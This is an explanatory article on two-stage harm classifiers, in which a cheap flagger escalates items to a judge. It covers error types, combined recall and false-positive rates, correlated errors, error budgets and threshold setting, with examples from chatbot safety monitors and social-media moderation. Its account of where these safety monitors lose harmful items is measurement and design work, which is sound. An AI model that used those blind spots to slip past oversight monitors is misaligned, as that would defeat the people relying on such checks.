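# Two-stage harm classifiers: how flagging and judging share the errors, and how to measure each

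## Two-stage harm classifiers and the errors they make

A two-stage harm classifier searches a large stream of content for harmful items in two steps. The first stage, the flagger, is a low-compute classifier that checks every item and picks out the suspicious ones. The second stage, the judge, is a slower and more accurate model, or a person, that examines only the flagged items and decides which are harmful. Social networks use these systems to find posts that break their rules, and AI companies use them to stop people from getting dangerous help from a chatbot. What counts as harmful depends on the operator's policy, which might cover hate speech or instructions for a chemical weapon, for example.

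Errors at the two stages have different consequences. If the flagger misses a harmful post, the post never reaches the judge, so improving the judge cannot fix the error. Wrongly flagging a harmless post harms its author only if the judge also gets it wrong. Anyone who wants to improve such a system, or check an operator's claims about it, has to know which stage an error came from.

### Why flag first and judge second

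The most obvious reason to use two stages is volume. People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, and according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, even thousands of reviewers cannot check them all. Volume also limits the use of large models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models that read a written policy and reason about whether a text breaks it. Running such a model on everything takes too much time and computing, so OpenAI puts small, fast classifiers in front of its in-house version, Safety Reasoner, for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Pereira's *SafeChat* (2026) describes a similar change to chat moderation at the delivery company DoorDash, where fast models now handle the obvious cases and a large language model scores only the nuanced ones.

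The savings from a two-stage classifier depend on the escalation rate, the share of all items that the flagger passes to the judge. The average cost per item is the flagger's cost plus the escalation rate times the judge's cost. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, whose flagger cost about a third as much to run as the judge and escalated about 10% of traffic. That comes to 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, or 43% of the cost of running the judge on everything. The flagger accounts for about 77% of that cost because it runs on every exchange. In a later version, the team replaced the flagger with a linear probe, which costs almost nothing to run because it is a simple calculation on internal activations that the chatbot already produces as it writes.

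If a flag blocks the user outright, nearly every flag has to be right, so the operator must set the classifier to let doubtful cases pass. If a flag leads only to a closer look, the operator can tolerate many more wrong flags. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* likens this second arrangement to passing a request up to a manager. Cunningham and colleagues accordingly tuned the flagger to catch the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's internal tests. They tuned the judge to flag only 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, when it worked alone. A fairly weak model can do the flagger's job, but the operator can't be as tolerant of missed attacks, because what the flagger lets through gets no closer look.

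Meta's platforms are an example of a system in which people act as judges. A model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and separate software then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a review team, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Meta's *How review teams work* explains that each reviewer works through a queue of such posts. Only the posts that go to review pass through two stages in the strict sense. When the software deletes a post at once, the first model's prediction is final, even if it is wrong. AI is also replacing the human judges. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reports that by June 2026 AI did half of the company's content review. A model that examines only flagged posts and gives the verdict is still a judge, just as a person would be.

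Anthropic's monitor for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons runs a small model, the probe, on every exchange between a user and Claude. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a much larger classifier reads the question and answer together. The final score is a weighted average, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, so the probe still affects the result after escalation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first tier detects a topic, such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for attempts to get around the safeguards. A topic filter flags a student's harmless biology question by design, but the flag is still a false alarm in the terms used below.

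### How an item can end

Arguments about moderation often depend on what counts as a mistake. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports complaints from Meta employees that the company's AI systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave up. Meta answered that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. It is hard to tell whether both sides mean the same thing by "mistake". The word could refer to removing a harmless post, leaving a violation up or removing a post under the wrong rule, and these errors need separate names.

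A harmful item can end in four ways:

- Missed at flagging: the flagger lets the item through, and the judge never sees it.
- False dismissal: the flagger picks the item out, and the judge clears it.
- Wrong category: the judge upholds the item as harmful but assigns it to the wrong kind or severity of harm.
- Correct: the judge upholds the item under the right heading.

A harmless item can have three outcomes. Usually the flagger lets it pass, which is correct and requires only the flagger to run. If the flagger picks it out, that is a false alarm, whatever the judge then decides. If the judge clears the item, the mistake is corrected, though this takes some time. If the judge upholds the flag, that is a false confirmation, and the operator then removes a post or refuses a request that broke no rule. The usual term "false positive" covers both false alarms and false confirmations, which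 is a good reason to avoid it for single items in a two-stage system.

Misclassification means any wrong verdict by the judge, whether a false dismissal, a false confirmation or a wrong category. Some of these errors also affect later flagging. Meta trains its detection models on reviewers' decisions, so a false dismissal can enter the training data as an example of acceptable content and make the flagger slightly worse.

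Assigning the wrong category is the easiest of these errors to overlook, because the system did catch the item. The error matters where the response depends on the category. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner sorts outputs into a detailed taxonomy that determines how the system responds. Meta's reviewers mark which policy a post violates, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. Whether a test detects the error depends on the scoring. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. (Reference labels are the labels treated as true in a test, and usually come from experts or a stronger model.) If the test had scored only whether the models could tell harmful content from harmless, some of the answers marked wrong would have counted as correct.

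### One million items

In this invented example, a platform receives 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 are harmful. The flagger catches 95% of the harmful items and also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The judge upholds the flags on 90% of the harmful items that reach it and 1% of the harmless ones. One in ten of the upheld harmful items gets the wrong category. The table shows the number of items at each stage, rounded to whole numbers.

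| Step | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Items received | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagger lets through | 50 (missed at flagging) | 949,050 (correct) | 949,100 |
| Flagger flags | 950 | 49,950 (false alarms) | 50,900 |
| Judge clears | 95 (false dismissals) | 49,450 (correct) | 49,545 |
| Judge upholds | 855 | 500 (false confirmations) | 1,355 |
| – in the right category | 769 (correct) | – | – |
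| – in the wrong category | 86 | – | – |

Five rates summarise these counts. Each is a fraction, and most confusion about them comes from the denominator.

| Rate | Definition | Flagger | Judge | Whole system |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base rate | harmful items ÷ all items seen | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Recall | harmful items caught ÷ all harmful items seen | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| False-positive rate | harmless items treated as harmful ÷ all harmless items seen | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
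| Precision | harmful items caught ÷ all items treated as harmful | 1.9% | 63% | 63% |
| Escalation rate | items flagged ÷ all items received | 5.1% | – | – |

Recall is called "sensitivity" in medicine. "Treated as harmful" means flagged when measuring the flagger, and upheld when measuring the judge or the whole system. System recall is the product of the two stages' recalls, 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. This figure includes the 86 harmful items that were upheld but put in the wrong category. If the category must also be correct, system recall is about 77%.

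Flagging raises the base rate of harmful items from one in 1,000 to about one in 54, or 1.9%, in the judge's queue. This is also the flagger's precision, since both are 950 harmful items divided by 50,900 flagged items. Although harmful items are now almost nineteen times as common, the judge still clears 97% of the queue. The system's precision is only about 63% because most of the queue is harmless. The judge wrongly upholds just one harmless item in a hundred, but that adds up to 500 errors, against 855 harmful items rightly upheld. For comparison, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of enforcement on Facebook at around 91%.

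If the platform removed everything the flagger flagged, it would take down 49,950 harmless items. The judge reduces that number to 500 but also lets through 95 harmful items that the flagger had caught. The flagger saves labour. At one minute per item, a human judge needs about 850 hours to review the flagged items and would need nearly 16,700 hours to review all one million items.

Overall accuracy, the share of items that get the correct final decision, is nearly useless here. The system scores over 99.9%, but a system that let everything through would score exactly 99.9%, because 999,000 of the million items are harmless.

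The false-positive rate is easy to mistake for the share of all traffic that a system blocks. In the example, the false-positive rate is 0.05%, but the system blocks 0.14% of all traffic because the blocked items include 855 that are harmful. Published reports do not always distinguish between the two measures. Anthropic describes 0.05% as its monitor's refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues define the same figure as the proportion of queries refused.

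The judge's rates apply only to flagged items and may be quite different on ordinary traffic. The harmless items in the queue are those the flagger escalated as suspicious, such as a news report that quotes a threat, and they tend to be harder to classify than a holiday photograph. A judge tested alone on everyday conversations may flag 0.1% of them, the setting that Cunningham and colleagues chose. If those flagged are all harmless and fall within the 10% that a flagger would escalate, the judge's false-positive rate on the escalated conversations is about 1%, ten times as high. A rate measured on ordinary traffic should therefore not be used in a calculation about flagged items, or the reverse.

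A real operator never sees the whole table of counts. Its logs contain only the last column, which gives the total numbers of items received, flagged, cleared and upheld. To split those totals into harmful and harmless items, the operator needs reference labels. For the 949,100 items that the flagger let through, that means searching for 50 harmful ones, about one in 19,000.

### Error budgets

An error budget is the total error that a system is allowed, divided among its parts and the kinds of error they make. The idea comes from precision engineering. Optical designers were already setting tolerances this way when Donaldson, an engineer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, applied the method around 1980 to a lathe that cuts large optics with a diamond tool (Hale, *Principles and Techniques for Designing Precision Machines*, 1999). An engineer lists every source of error, estimates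 how much each one adds to the error in the finished part, and combines the estimates. The method assumes that the total error in a given direction is the sum of the components in that direction, and that each component has a physical cause that someone can find and measure.

One early budget for that lathe put the distortion from the fixture that holds the workpiece at 75 nanometres, the effect of drift in the measuring laser's frequency at 3, and the combined error from all sources at about 95, so a better laser would have made almost no difference. Besides showing where improvements would help most, a budget lets the designer set a requirement for each part of the machine before anyone builds it. An error-budget guide from MIT starts with a rough apportionment among the machine's axes, on the assumption that none of them should "work harder" than another, before making a detailed budget.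 Dividing a classifier's errors between flagger and judge is the same kind of exercise, although there is no reason to expect equal shares to be best.

Software engineers later gave the term a second meaning, an allowance that a service uses up over time. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on running large online services, defines the budget as the gap between a reliability target and perfection. If a service must answer 99.999% of queries in a quarter, its budget is a failure rate of 0.001%, and a fault that makes 0.0002% of queries fail uses a fifth of it. While some budget remains, developers may release new features. When it runs out, they stop releasing and work on reliability instead. This policy assumes that errors are worth preventing only up to a point, because each further improvement takes more effort and users notice it less.

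Both senses apply to harm classifiers. Suppose the operator in the example accepts losing 150 of the 1,000 harmful items. The flagger loses 50 and the judge loses 95, which leaves 5 of the allowance. False confirmations need a separate allowance because leaving up a harmful post and taking down a harmless one hurt different people, and fewer errors of one kind don't make up for too many of the other.

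The classifier's error budget is easier to keep than the lathe's in one respect, because lost items can simply be added. Errors in a machine can partly cancel, and Hale finds no agreed rule for combining them, with straight addition too pessimistic and the usual alternative, the square root of the summed squares, somewhat optimistic. In the classifier, the judge cannot dismiss an item that the flagger never passed on, so the 50 items the flagger missed and the 95 the judge dismissed total 145.

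## How errors combine across two stages

A two-stage system can lose harmful items at either stage, and the two losses add up. The system removes a harmless item only if both stages get it wrong, so the error rates for harmless items multiply. A judge is therefore very good at reducing wrongful removals, but it can only lower recall.

### The product rules

Call the flagger's recall r₁ and its false-positive rate f₁, and call the judge's r₂ and f₂. The judge's two rates must come from flagged items, the only ones it sees. If the system treats an item as harmful only when both stages do, then:

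- system recall = r₁ × r₂
- system false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

In the example, these give the 85.5% and 0.05% found earlier, or 855 harmful items caught and 500 harmless ones wrongly upheld.

The flagger passes on 95% of the harmful items and the judge upholds 90% of those, so the two stages together catch 85.5%. Multiplying the rates doesn't require the two models' errors to be independent, because the 90% is measured only on harmful items the flagger passed on. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, make the same point about lightweight safety monitors for models that read images and text.

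Medicine uses the same arrangement when only patients who test positive get a second test. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) compares this with giving everyone both tests and requiring two positives. The two methods are equally accurate, but testing in sequence takes fewer tests. In the example, the two stages run a total of 1,050,900 times instead of two million.

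The judge's workload depends on the flagger's two rates and the base rate, b. The escalation rate is b × r₁ + (1 − b) × f₁, or 0.095% + 4.995% = 5.09% in the example. Nearly all of these escalations are false alarms (the second term), so the judge can have a long queue even when harm is rare. False alarms can also dominate when the target is fairly common. In *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026), 8% of the camera frames showed a defect, but the first stage forwarded 53% of all frames, and 85% of those were false alarms.

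Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) gave an early account of the false-alarm problem in software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small network whose logs record 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000 raises 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson expected the security officer to stop caring about alarms at that rate. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in 100,000. Several detectors of the time had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than that.

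Adding a judge is another way to achieve the same result. If the judge cleared 99 of the 100 daily false alarms and kept both intrusions, two in three of the remaining alarms would be real, even though neither stage alone has an error rate close to one in 100,000.

### What the judge cannot recover

The share of harmful items that the system misses is (1 − r₁) + r₁ × (1 − r₂), which in the example is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%. The first term is the share missed at flagging and the second is the share falsely dismissed at judging, so every miss belongs to exactly one stage.

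The 500 false confirmations do not divide up this way, because each required an error by both the flagger and the judge. Halving either f₁ or f₂ brings the number down to 250.

With a perfect judge, r₂ is 1 and system recall equals r₁, so the system's recall can never exceed the flagger's. In the example, replacing the judge with a flawless one would recover 95 harmful items but still lose the 50 that the flagger missed. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) warn in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* that the same applies to medical tests, where a first test with poor recall makes the whole sequence perform poorly, however good the second one is.

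Raising the share of harmful items that a flagger catches can mean forwarding most of the traffic. *WebOverlay* (2026) describes a model that detects overlays on web pages, and an attempt to save money by putting a smaller image model in front of it. On 2,364 pages, the smaller model had to forward 89% of the traffic to keep 95% of the overlays. When it forwarded 47%, it missed 31% of the overlays, and the larger model could not recover them. The paper recommends running the larger model on every page and using the two-stage version only when traffic peaks, which is right for a flagger this weak. A flagger is worth having only if it can discard most of the traffic while keeping nearly all the harmful items.

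The judge limits recall too. Since the system needs both stages to agree, its recall cannot exceed that of either stage alone on the same items, as Böttcher and colleagues show.

Some flagged items get no verdict because the judge times out or a provider's filter blocks the text. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, found that tools that test AI systems by attacking them often counted an attack as failed when they couldn't score it. A harm classifier makes the same mistake if it clears items that the judge couldn't process, which lowers r₂ even though the judge made no wrong decision. If this happened to 5% of the 855 harmful items that the judge would have upheld, the system would miss another 43. Noumi and colleagues expect the worst cases to go unscored most often, since those are the ones that trigger blocks, and they recommend recording "unscoreable" as a separate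 outcome.

### When both stages err on the same items

The product rules give the wrong answer when the judge's rates come from somewhere other than the queue. Suppose the operator tests the judge on ordinary traffic and finds that it wrongly upholds 0.1% of harmless items. Multiplying gives 999,000 × 0.05 × 0.001, or about 50 false confirmations. The real number is about 500, because the judge wrongly upholds 1% of the harmless items that the flagger passes to it.

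If the judge saw all 999,000 harmless items, it would wrongly uphold 999 of them. The flagger flags half of those 999, because content that triggers it also tends to mislead the judge. The calculation assumes that the flagger flags only 5% of them, the same as for any other harmless item.

The missing condition is conditional independence. Among harmless items, the judge must be as likely to err on flagged items as on unflagged ones, and the same must hold among harmful items. The two stages can still agree often overall, because both respond to harm.

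A stage's likelihood ratio is its recall divided by its false-positive rate. The flagger's is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, and the judge's, measured on flagged items, is 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90. The odds that an item is harmful start at 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 19 and then by 90 raises them to 1.71 to 1, so the system's precision is 63%. If the judge's rates are measured on ordinary traffic instead, its ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.001 = 900, and the predicted precision is 94%. Ratios measured separately multiply correctly only if the two stages' errors are independent once we know whether the item is harmful. An operator who assumed this would expect one removal in 18 to be wrongful, when the actual rate is more than one in three.

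Noumi and colleagues work through a case with a base rate of 5%, in which a second stage raises precision from 14% to 57% if the errors are independent. They then have the judge copy the first stage's mistakes some of the time. As the copying increases, the judge's likelihood ratio falls towards 1, where its verdict adds no information. When errors are rare, even a little copying can sharply raise the judge's error rate. In the running example, a judge that repeated the flagger's mistake on 0.9% of false alarms, and otherwise erred at its ordinary rate of 0.1%, would be wrong on 1% of them, which accounts for the whole tenfold difference.

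Overlaps of this size also occur in medical data. Fanshawe and colleagues analyse a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. Of 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors had been independent, about 11 patients would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. The correlation between the two results was 0.48. Repeating the same test is an extreme case, much like asking one model the same question again. In the running example, the correlation between the stages' errors is only about 0.07, but the prediction that assumes independence is off by a larger factor because a small correlation matters more when errors are rarer.

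Among harmful items, the overlap in errors improves recall. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that if the second test tends to agree with the first, its recall is higher among patients who have already tested positive. Similarly, a blatant threat is easy for both stages to catch, and the flagger has often already missed the harmful items that the judge would miss. Böttcher and colleagues compared nine antibody tests for the coronavirus in pairs. On average, both tests in a pair detected an infection 1.42 times as often as independence predicts. Predictions based on testing each stage separately therefore tend to underestimate both recall and false confirmations.

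Among uninfected people in the same antibody data, two negatives came up 0.99 times as often as predicted. This is only weak evidence of independence, because when nearly every harmless item correctly gets two negatives, the ratio hardly changes even if the stages share many of their false positives. In the running example, it would be 1.0005 with ten times the predicted number of false confirmations. Finding out whether two stages share their false positives requires counting the items that both got wrong.

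An operator who knows only how each stage performs on ordinary traffic can still put limits on their combined performance. If one stage labels a share x of some group of items harmful and the other labels a share y harmful, the share that both label harmful is at most the smaller of x and y, and at least x + y − 1, or zero if that is negative. Böttcher and colleagues call these limits the Boole–Fréchet inequalities. No tighter limits are possible without knowing how the stages are related. The table applies them to the example, with a judge that upholds 90% of all harmful items and 0.1% of all harmless ones when tested on ordinary traffic.

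| Outcome | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful items caught, of 1,000 | 850 | 855 | 900 |
| False confirmations, of 999,000 harmless items | 0 | 50 | 999 |

Testing each stage separately therefore gives a fairly narrow range for recall but a very wide one for false confirmations. Statisticians often write the true joint rate as the product of the two separate rates plus a covariance, which measures how much the two results vary together. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses the midpoint between independence and the upper limit to represent moderate dependence. Here that midpoint is about 525 false confirmations, so the example's 500 is consistent with moderate dependence.

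The remedy is to make the stages different. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* treats independence as reasonable to assume only for tests that rest on different biology, such as a visual examination of tissue and a genetic test. Noumi and colleagues recommend a judge from a different provider, a judge that examines a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule that checks something the first model can't fake. They regard two prompts to the same model as a single detector with extra delay. The same items can still be hard for different models, so the operator has to measure f₂ on the queue either way.

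### Dividing a recall target

Many combinations of flagging recall (r₁) and judging recall give the same system recall. To reach a system recall of 90%, the judge needs a recall of 0.90 ÷ r₁, which gives the following choices.

| Flagger's recall | Judge's recall needed | Missed at flagging | False dismissals |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| 95% | 94.7% | 50 | 50 |
| 99% | 90.9% | 10 | 90 |
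| 100% | 90% | 0 | 100 |

A designer can avoid the division by choosing what share of harmful items the system may lose and splitting that share between the two stages. If the allowance is 10%, the flagger and the judge might get 5% each. The judge's 5% applies only to the 95% of items that reach it, so the total loss is 5% + 4.75% = 9.75%, slightly inside the allowance. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic for a language model that first shortlists answers and then picks one. If each step may fail 10% of the time, the paper's guarantee allows 19% errors overall.

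The rule also holds when the relationship between the stages is unknown. Suppose both recalls are measured on ordinary harmful items and each is 95%. Joint recall is then at least 0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 90%, which matches the rule, however the errors overlap. Li and colleagues' 19% is slightly tighter than the plain sum of 20%, but it requires the extra assumption that the shortlist is no worse on cases where the model is confident enough to pick an answer.

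The system's false-positive rate is the flagger's false-positive rate multiplied by the share of harmless flagged items that the judge wrongly confirms. A system rate of about 0.05% could come from 5% at the flagger and 1% at the judge, or from 17% and 0.3%.

A judge with a recall of 90.9%, as in the third row of the table, is easier to build than one with 94.7%, but it has more items to review. A flagger reaches higher recall by accepting weaker evidence, which also raises f₁ by an amount that depends on the flagger's discriminability (d′). If raising the flagger's recall from 95% to 99% raises f₁ from 5% to 17%, the judge receives about 171,000 items instead of 51,000. At a minute each, review takes about 2,850 hours instead of 850.

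If the operator has only 850 hours, the longer queue does not raise system recall. Reviewers who took items from it at random would reach 30% of them, and system recall would fall to about 27%. If they took the items with the highest flagger scores first, they would review much the same items as before, and recall would return to its earlier level. The judge's capacity would then determine the flagger's effective threshold, regardless of the operator's setting.

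The severity of each kind of error matters too. If the flagger's recall rises from 95% to 99% and the example's judge keeps its 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate, the system catches 36 more harmful items. It also produces about 1,200 more false confirmations, or 33 for each additional catch, and adds 55 hours of review. The true ratio is probably lower, since the newly flagged items are less suspicious and should be easier for the judge to clear. Still, the change makes sense only if missing a harmful item is many times worse than removing a harmless one, which may well be true for instructions for a chemical weapon but is hard to argue for rude comments.

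These considerations favour choosing both thresholds together. *CascadeFilter* (2026) does this for a system that filters documents with a small model and sends the uncertain ones to a more expensive model. It searches a grid of threshold pairs for the cheapest pair that meets an overall accuracy target. It makes sense to search for them together because the first threshold determines how many documents go through the second step, and both determine how many reach the expensive model. A harm classifier would need targets other than accuracy, such as a minimum recall and a maximum number of false confirmations.

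### Strict agreement or a weighted sum

When both stages must agree before a request is flagged, a poor judge can greatly reduce recall by dismissing correct flags. In one of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the first stage alone caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the harmless ones. Adding a second stage that had to confirm each flag lowered the false-positive rate to zero, but it also lowered recall to 29.9%. The test set contained 117 requests of each kind, so the judge cleared three false alarms and dismissed 69 harmful requests that the first stage had caught. The first stage's recall is inflated because some photographs in the test also appeared in its training data, but the 69 dismissals are still the judge's errors.

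The opposite rule treats an item as harmful if either stage does, so the judge has to check everything the flagger lets through. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, this rule raised recall from 88.0% to 92.3% and the false-positive rate from 2.6% to 4.3%. Half of the requests in that test were harmful. On a platform where only one item in 1,000 is harmful, the judge would have to examine about 95% of all traffic, so the flagger would save it little work.

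A weighted sum lets a high score from one stage offset a low score from the other. Anthropic's monitor for weapons-related requests, described earlier, multiplies the probe's score by 0.55 and the larger classifier's by 0.45 and adds the results. With invented thresholds, suppose the system escalates an item when the probe's score reaches 0.3 and acts when the weighted sum reaches 0.5. An item with a probe score of 0.9 and a classifier score of 0.2 gets 0.495 + 0.09 = 0.585, so the system acts on it. Under strict agreement, where the classifier's score must also reach its own threshold, here 0.5, the system would clear the same item. The weighted sum can also be more lenient, since the system would act on scores of 0.35 and 0.6 under strict agreement, but their weighted sum is only 0.46.

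The weighted sum keeps information that strict agreement discards, since a veto treats a flag that barely passed the same as a near-certain one. But it protects less against false confirmations. With these invented thresholds, any probe score above 0.91 confirms the item even if the classifier gives it a zero, so one confident mistake by the flagger is enough to cause a false confirmation. Raising the final threshold to 0.6 would restore some of the protection, because the probe contributes at most 0.55 and the classifier would have to supply the rest.

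The product rules still hold for a weighted system if r₂ and f₂ describe the final decision on flagged items rather than the judge's verdict alone. The ceiling also holds, because items the flagger doesn't flag never get a second score.

If the stages' errors are independent and each score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the best rule is to add the scores with equal weights, since adding the logarithms multiplies the ratios. If the errors overlap, plain addition counts the same evidence twice, and the weights have to correct for it. Statisticians usually fit the weights by regression, which, as Fanshawe and colleagues note, generally requires both results for every case. A two-stage system has both scores only for flagged items, so weights fitted to its logs suit the current queue. If the operator later lowers the flagger's threshold, those weights may not fit the new items that come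 in.

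## Signal detection theory for flagging and judging

Lowering the flagger's threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. Signal detection theory predicts how many extra false alarms come with each extra catch. It measures how well a classifier distinguishes harmful items from harmless ones separately from how much evidence it requires to flag an item. The theory began in the 1950s at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, where, according to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of ideal detectors and Spike Tanner applied it to human perception. The standard textbook is *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), by David Green and John Swets.

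### Two distributions and a threshold

Suppose a classifier gives every item a score for how harmful it looks. Harmful items tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two score distributions overlap, so a news report that quotes a threat may outscore a veiled threat. The classifier flags everything above a threshold. Its recall is the share of harmful items above that threshold, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold.

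In the simplest version of the theory, both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. Two numbers then describe the classifier completely:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is recall and F is the false-positive rate. The function z is the inverse of the cumulative standard normal distribution. It converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.05) is −1.64. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the means of the two distributions. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between them. The classifier requires stronger evidence than a neutral one if c is positive, and weaker evidence if c is negative.

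*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives an example of two people trying to recognise faces they saw earlier. The first correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. For the second, the figures are 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of 2, so their memories are equally good, even though the first person gets 84% of answers right and the second gets 74%. Their scores differ because the second person says "old" more readily, with a c of −1 instead of 0.

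The running example gives these values:

| | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagger | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |
| Judge, on flagged items | 90% | 1% | 3.61 | 0.52 |
| Whole system | 85.5% | 0.05% | 4.35 | 1.12 |

The judge looks only slightly better than the flagger, but its rates come from the harder items in the queue. With the rates used earlier for ordinary traffic, a 90% hit rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the same judge has a d′ of 4.37.

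The whole system's d′ is 4.35, almost the same as the judge's 4.37 on ordinary traffic. So in this example, the flagger saves a lot of labour but does not improve how well the system separates harmful from harmless items.

### Where to put the threshold

An operator should flag an item if letting it pass would cost more, on average, than flagging it. That is the case when the odds that the item is harmful exceed the cost of a wrong flag divided by the cost of a miss. The odds start from the base rate, b, and the item's score multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common that score is among harmful items than among harmless ones. The best threshold is therefore the score at which the likelihood ratio equals

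β = [(1 − b) ÷ b] × [cost of a wrong flag ÷ cost of a miss].

Strictly, each cost is the cost of the wrong decision minus the cost of the right one. *Finding the Optimal Threshold* derives the rule from all four costs and shows that it picks the point where the ROC curve has slope β. When the distributions are normal with equal spread, c = ln β ÷ d′.

In a screening example from the National Academies, finding a slow-growing cancer early gains the patient half a year of life, and a false positive takes away 0.05 years, a tenth as much. A neutral threshold (β = 1) would be best if one person in 11 had the disease. If the disease were rarer, a positive result should require stronger evidence.

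*CAD optimal operating point* discusses the same choice for software that marks suspicious spots on medical images and passes them to a radiologist or another AI stage. There, a false alarm usually wastes only the time needed to check it. To see how much this matters, suppose each review counts as a loss of 1, a wrongful removal as 100 and a missed harmful item as 800. These values are invented, but they make the example's judge threshold of 0.52 exactly optimal.

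If the flagger removed posts alone, β would be 999 × 100 ÷ 800 = 125 and the best c would be 1.47. The flagger would catch only 57% of harmful posts and wrongly remove about 930 harmless ones. If a judge reviews each flagged post, a false alarm leads to one review and a 1% chance of a wrongful removal, an expected loss of 2 units. Flagging a harmful post avoids an expected loss of 0.9 × 800 units, less 1 for the review, or 719. β is then 999 × 2 ÷ 719 = 2.8, the best c is 0.31, and the flagger catches 91% of harmful posts.

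At these costs, the flagger should send the judge any item with more than about a one in 360 chance of being harmful, whereas the judge should uphold a flag only if the chance is above one in nine.

The example's flagger, with a c of 0, flags more readily than these costs justify. Its threshold would be right if missing a harmful item were as bad as about 2,200 reviews. Aiming for 99% recall would be right if a miss were as bad as about 21,000 reviews, or 210 wrongful removals. Both figures assume that the judge stays the same, although an operator who considered misses that bad should also lower the judge's threshold.

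### Moving the flagger's threshold

With a d′ of 3.29, the flagger's false-positive rate is about 17% at 99% recall. Since z(0.99) is 2.33, z(F) is 2.33 − 3.29 = −0.96. Reaching this recall requires lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.68. The table shows the results for the million items, first if the judge's rates stay at 90% and 1%, and then if the two stages' scores are correlated.

| | Flagger at 95% recall | At 99%, judge's rates unchanged | At 99%, correlated scores |
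|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Missed at flagging | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| False dismissals | 95 | 99 | 99 |
| All misses | 145 | 109 | 109 |
| Items the judge must review | 51,000 | 171,000 | 171,000 |
| False confirmations | 500 | 1,700 | 780 |
| Precision | 63% | 34% | 53% |

The figure of 1,700 false confirmations is too high if the judge wrongly upholds only 0.1% of harmless items in ordinary traffic, because it would then make only 999 such errors even if it reviewed every item on the platform. The 1% rate applies to the original queue and should fall as less suspicious items are added.

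The last column applies the model from *A two-stage detection model applied to skilled visual search by radiologists* (Swensson, 1980). The model gives each item two scores, one from an initial filter and one from a closer evaluation, and counts the item as positive only if both scores pass their thresholds. The scores are jointly normal, and their correlation represents how far the two stages respond to the same features. In the running example, a correlation of 0.49 among harmless items reproduces the 500 false confirmations in the original queue. (The earlier figure of 0.07 is the correlation between the errors themselves, which is much lower because errors are rare.) Lowering the flagger's threshold in the same model raises false confirmations to 780 and lowers the judge's false-positive rate from 1% to just under 0.5%. Each additional catch then comes with about 8 false confirmations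 instead of 33.

The flagger gave the new harmful items low scores, and the judge may score them low too. The table assumes that it doesn't. If the flagger's and judge's scores for harmful items had the same 0.49 correlation, the system would miss about 120 items instead of 109.

Swensson tested the model on chest X-rays. Eight radiologists looked for 47 abnormalities among 82 harmless features that resembled them. They did better when they searched the images themselves than when the researchers pointed to each feature and asked them to judge it. According to the model, the radiologists' quick first look separated abnormalities from harmless features better than their deliberate evaluation did. The correlation between the stages had to be above 0.4 to fit these results. In a second set of experiments, on small nodules in the lung, a correlation of zero fitted best among models that used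 the same correlation for nodules and harmless features. The correlation evidently depends on what people are looking for, so an operator can't assume that a value measured for one kind of harm applies to another.

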